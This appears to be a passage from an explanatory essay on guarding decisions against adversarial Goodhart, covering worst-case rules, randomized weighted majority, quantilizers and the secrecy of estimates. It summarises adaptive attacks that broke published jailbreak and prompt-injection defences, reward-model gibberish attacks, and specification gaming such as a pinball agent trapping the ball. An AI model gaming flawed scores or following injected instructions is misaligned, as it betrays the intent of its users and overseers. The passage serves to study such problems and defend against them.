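| 99% safe | 39.6 | 0.4 | Not tested |

The worst-case rule did much better when the prior gave risky worlds a probability of 1% and the true figure was 99%. In safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's regret equalled the loss from choosing the worse arm 99 times, at 0.4 each time.

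### Is a worst-case rule a prior in disguise?

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent got the same result as a Bayesian who thought that 99% of worlds were risky. Armstrong would see this as a reason to be Bayesian from the start. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, he argues that anyone who prefers a minimum over the hypotheses needs a reason to expect it to work better. With that reason, they can ask how bad the feared outcome is and how much they would give up to avoid it, then put the answers into the Bayesian mixture. Unlike the minimum, the mixture can weigh the danger against other gains.

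Armstrong's example concerns variables that may be necessary for anything to have value, such as the existence of conscious minds. If one of them is below its critical level, an agent that maximizes the minimum will sacrifice any amount of another variable for a tiny chance of raising the low one. He admits that he compared a carefully built mixture with a crude minimum, and that he hasn't fully proved his general claim.

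A theorem in statistical decision theory partly supports using a worst-case rule in place of a model of the adversary. If there are finitely many options and hypotheses and the agent may choose at random, the highest expected value it can guarantee equals the expected value an optimal Bayesian would get under the prior that makes that value lowest. This prior is called least favourable, and the maximin rule is one of the Bayesian's best choices under it.

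The health agency's table illustrates this. If the agency builds the wing with probability 1/7 and pays for the clinics otherwise, its expected value is

- 6 + 3/7 = 6.43 if years of life gained is the correct measure,
- 5 + 3/7 = 5.43 if it is patients treated,
- 7 − 11/7 = 5.43 if it is help for the worst off.

The guarantee rises from 5 to 5.43, and no other mixture guarantees more. The least favourable prior gives the three measures probabilities of 0, 11/14 and 3/14. Under that prior, both projects have an expected value of 5.43.

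But because the two projects tie, a Bayesian with this prior has no reason to randomize. It could build the wing every time, and an adversary who controlled which measure was correct could then limit its payoff to −4. A reader of Armstrong's post made a similar objection, using the example of an agent that has to drive across a minefield. An opponent the agent can't predict has hidden a limited number of mines, some of which may be duds. The reader argued that the agent needs game theory to work out how to randomize its route.

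Suppose an adversary puts a mine on one of two roads. When a vehicle passes, the mine explodes 90% of the time if it is on the north road and 30% of the time if it is on the south road. A driver who takes the north road a quarter of the time has a 22.5% chance of an explosion, whichever road the mine is on. If the adversary also puts the mine on the north road a quarter of the time, both roads are equally dangerous. A Bayesian driver who knows this has no reason to prefer either road, so it could drive north every day. Once the adversary notices and always mines the north road, the chance of an explosion rises to 90%. The Bayesian can avoid this by including the adversary's ability to predict it among its hypotheses, but then it has to model the adversary.

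The least favourable prior also depends on which projects are available. If the agency's alternative to the clinics scored −4, 9 and 9 instead of 9, 8 and −4, the prior's probability for help for the worst off would fall from 3/14 to zero, and its probability for years of life gained would be 2/7. A posterior that represents actual beliefs should change only in response to evidence, and a new set of projects is evidence about what is valuable only if somebody chose the set strategically.

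Armstrong's argument therefore works for an agent that can say why it fears the worst case and roughly how likely that case is. Such an agent gives up too much by ignoring its own estimates. The theorem doesn't help an agent that has no trustworthy probabilities for what its adversary will do. To calculate the least favourable prior, that agent would have to solve the game against the adversary, and it would still have to decide which hypotheses to include.

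### Randomizing against an opponent who can predict

Demski argues in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that an agent probably has to randomize to overcome adversarial Goodhart. An adversary who knows V can calculate a deterministic agent's choice and prepare for it.

*Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives a short proof of how bad this can be. An agent predicts A or B in each of T rounds, and an adversary decides which answer is correct:

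1. The agent is deterministic, so the adversary can work out its next prediction and make the other answer correct. The agent is wrong in all T rounds.
2. Compare two constant predictors, one that always answers A and one that always answers B. Exactly one of them is wrong in each round.
3. Together they make T mistakes, so the better one makes at most T/2.

With more options, a deterministic agent can fall further behind the best fixed option. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) shows that an adversary can make such an agent with K options incur the full loss in every round, while the best fixed option incurs it in at most one round in K. The agent's regret, its extra loss compared with the best fixed option, then grows in proportion to the number of rounds. *Better Bounds for the Distributed Experts Problem* (2026) notes that no deterministic algorithm can avoid this.

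Randomized weighted majority is an algorithm that does avoid it. It gives each of N predictors, called experts, a weight of 1. In each round it follows one expert, chosen with probability proportional to its weight, and then multiplies the weight of every expert that was wrong by 1 − ε. If the best expert makes L mistakes, the expected number of mistakes M satisfies

M ≤ (1 + ε)L + (ln N)/ε.

The proof tracks the total weight, which starts at N. In a round where the agent is wrong with probability m, the total falls by the fraction εm, so after all rounds it is at most N·e^(−εM). The total is also at least the best expert's weight, (1 − ε)^L. Comparing the logarithms of these two limits and using −ln(1 − ε) ≤ ε + ε², which holds for ε up to one half, gives the bound.

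With two experts, 10,000 rounds and L = 5,000, the best ε is about 0.012. The randomized agent then makes at most 5,118 mistakes in expectation, while the adversary can make any deterministic agent err in all 10,000 rounds. The randomized agent's bound holds even if the adversary knows the algorithm and all the weights, as long as it fixes the correct answer before the agent makes its random choice.

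The regret bound gives limited protection to an agent that wants to choose well, because it compares the agent only with its own experts. If those experts are reward models that all overrate the same gibberish, the agent can have no regret and still choose gibberish. The agent also has to learn after each round which experts were wrong. Someone who buys a hospital wing may not find out for years whether the advice was wrong, and may never buy another wing.

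### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed a randomized rule that needs no feedback. Her quantilizer starts from a base distribution over options, such as the actions people would ordinarily take. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, the quantilizer ranks these options by expected utility and draws one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer.

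Let D(a) be the probability of option a in the base distribution, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. The top fraction has a total probability of q, so drawing only from it multiplies the probability of each option there by 1/q and reduces all others to zero. If an option straddles the cutoff, only part of its probability counts. It follows that Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q, and for any cost c(a) that is never negative,

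Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)c(a).

The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. This bound holds for every cost function, so the agent doesn't have to know what harm the adversary intends.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely options, one of them a hidden disaster that loses 100. The base distribution's expected loss is 0.1. An adversary tampers with the disaster's score so that it ranks first. A maximizer chooses it and loses 100. A quantilizer with q = 0.1, which picks at random from the top tenth, chooses it 1% of the time and loses 1 on average, exactly ten times the base distribution's expected loss. When nobody interferes, the quantilizer does worse than the maximizer. In the normal model used earlier, the best of 1,000 options is worth about 2.29 on average, but a random one from the top tenth is worth only 1.24.

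In *Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment*, Demski considers an adversary whose total power to deceive is limited but who can use it all on one option or spread it over many. He thinks randomizing gives a solid guarantee against this adversary, unlike a Bayesian mixture. A commenter doubted that specifying the right class of adversaries is any easier than specifying the right class of utility functions. For quantilizers, the difficulty is instead in specifying the base distribution.

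An adversary who can add options to the base distribution can defeat the quantilizer. Suppose planted options make up a share e of the base and all score higher than everything else. They then fill a share e/q of the top fraction q, so the quantilizer picks one with probability e/q, or every time once e reaches q. If 1% of the base is planted, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks a planted option 10% of the time. With q = 0.02 it does so half the time, and with q = 0.01 always. The quantilizer's expected harm is still at most 1/q times that of the base, but the planted options have raised the base's expected harm. A developer who lowers q to get better results also lowers the share the adversary needs to plant. The base distribution therefore has to come from a source the adversary can't add to, which rules out public submissions, web pages and the product list of a shop where anyone can sell.

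Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, also points out that the base distribution may look safe only because its hidden benefits offset its hidden costs. If half of its options are worth 10 more than their scores and the other half 10 less, these differences average zero. But a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might choose only from the bad half and get 10 less than the score every time. Carey shows that the guarantee fails completely if hidden benefits have no upper limit.

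Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores and no adversary. In a pinball game, for instance, a maximizer could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers indefinitely. The quantilizers did better than a maximizer on all three tasks. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of human players on only one task, which involved making a simulated figure hop, and it needed q = 0.01 to do so. On the other two, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

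Repeated decisions weaken the bound. If a harm requires a particular combination of three choices, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make that combination 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as the base distribution does. An adversary who can make harm depend on a long series of small choices could exploit this. Demski adds that the method provides no way to determine how small q can safely be.

### Keeping the estimate secret

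All these rules assume that the adversary knows how the agent decides. An agent might instead try to hide its estimate, but each decision reveals something about it. Suppose the health agency keeps its posterior secret and publishes only the two projects' scores. A builder who knows how each measure rates the projects can write

9p₁ + 8p₂ − 4p₃ = 6.1
6p₁ + 5p₂ + 7p₃ = 5.9
p₁ + p₂ + p₃ = 1.

The only solution is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so two published scores reveal the whole posterior. If the agency answers only yes or no, each well-chosen proposal can still halve the possible range of one unknown probability, and seven answers narrow that range to less than one percentage point.

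Large neural networks are harder to recover, but an attacker doesn't need to recover one to exploit it. The gibberish attack by Zhang and colleagues needed only the reward model's scores. Other attacks need no access to the target, because the attacker can develop them on a similar model. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* concludes that developers can't rely on secrecy, since researchers have often broken systems without first querying them.

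Security engineers have assumed since the nineteenth century that an attacker knows a system's design. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, applied that standard to 12 published defences for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get harmful answers, and others to stop prompt injections, in which an outsider hides instructions in text that the model reads. Most of the original tests had reported attack success rates near zero, but many had used a fixed list of old attacks or a generic search not adapted to the defence.

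Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using gradients, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model suggested changes, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. The search and learning methods generate an attack, score it, keep the best attempts and repeat. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

| Defence | Earlier or static attacks | Adaptive attack |
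|---|---|---|
| Marking trusted text with special symbols | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Repeating the user's request after untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| A safety prompt optimized against known attacks | Not given here | 96% to 98% |

Human participants also found 265 successful attacks on the first of these defences and 178 on the second. One attack from the search presented the malicious task as a step the model had to complete before helping the user, so repeating the user's request did not stop it. Three of the 12 defences trained the model on examples of attacks, and they were also vulnerable, as hardened reward models were.

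These results show that a determined attacker can get through, but not how much effort it takes. Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed attackers large amounts of computing power and, in some tests, full access to the model. A defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day may still stop a casual fraudster. Secrecy can likewise delay attackers who get few attempts and can't obtain a copy of the system. How much it helps depends on what the agent hides, as in the attack on wine ratings.

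A secret is much harder to learn from past behaviour if the agent creates a new one for each decision. Randomized weighting and quantilizers both depend on such a secret, because the adversary must not know the random draw in advance. An agency can also randomize its metrics. In the discussion of *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, a commenter argued that randomization and mixtures of metrics can each reduce gaming, and that a good enough defence can make cheating harder than doing what the agency wants.

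Suppose a contract is worth 50 to a builder, and cheating on one metric costs 10. If the builder knows which metric the agency will use, cheating earns 40. If the agency draws one of ten metrics at random after the bids arrive, cheating on a single metric wins the contract a tenth of the time and loses 5 on average, and cheating on more metrics loses more. But a trick that works on three of the ten metrics for the same cost of 10 earns 5 on average, even though the builder never learns which metric the agency will draw.
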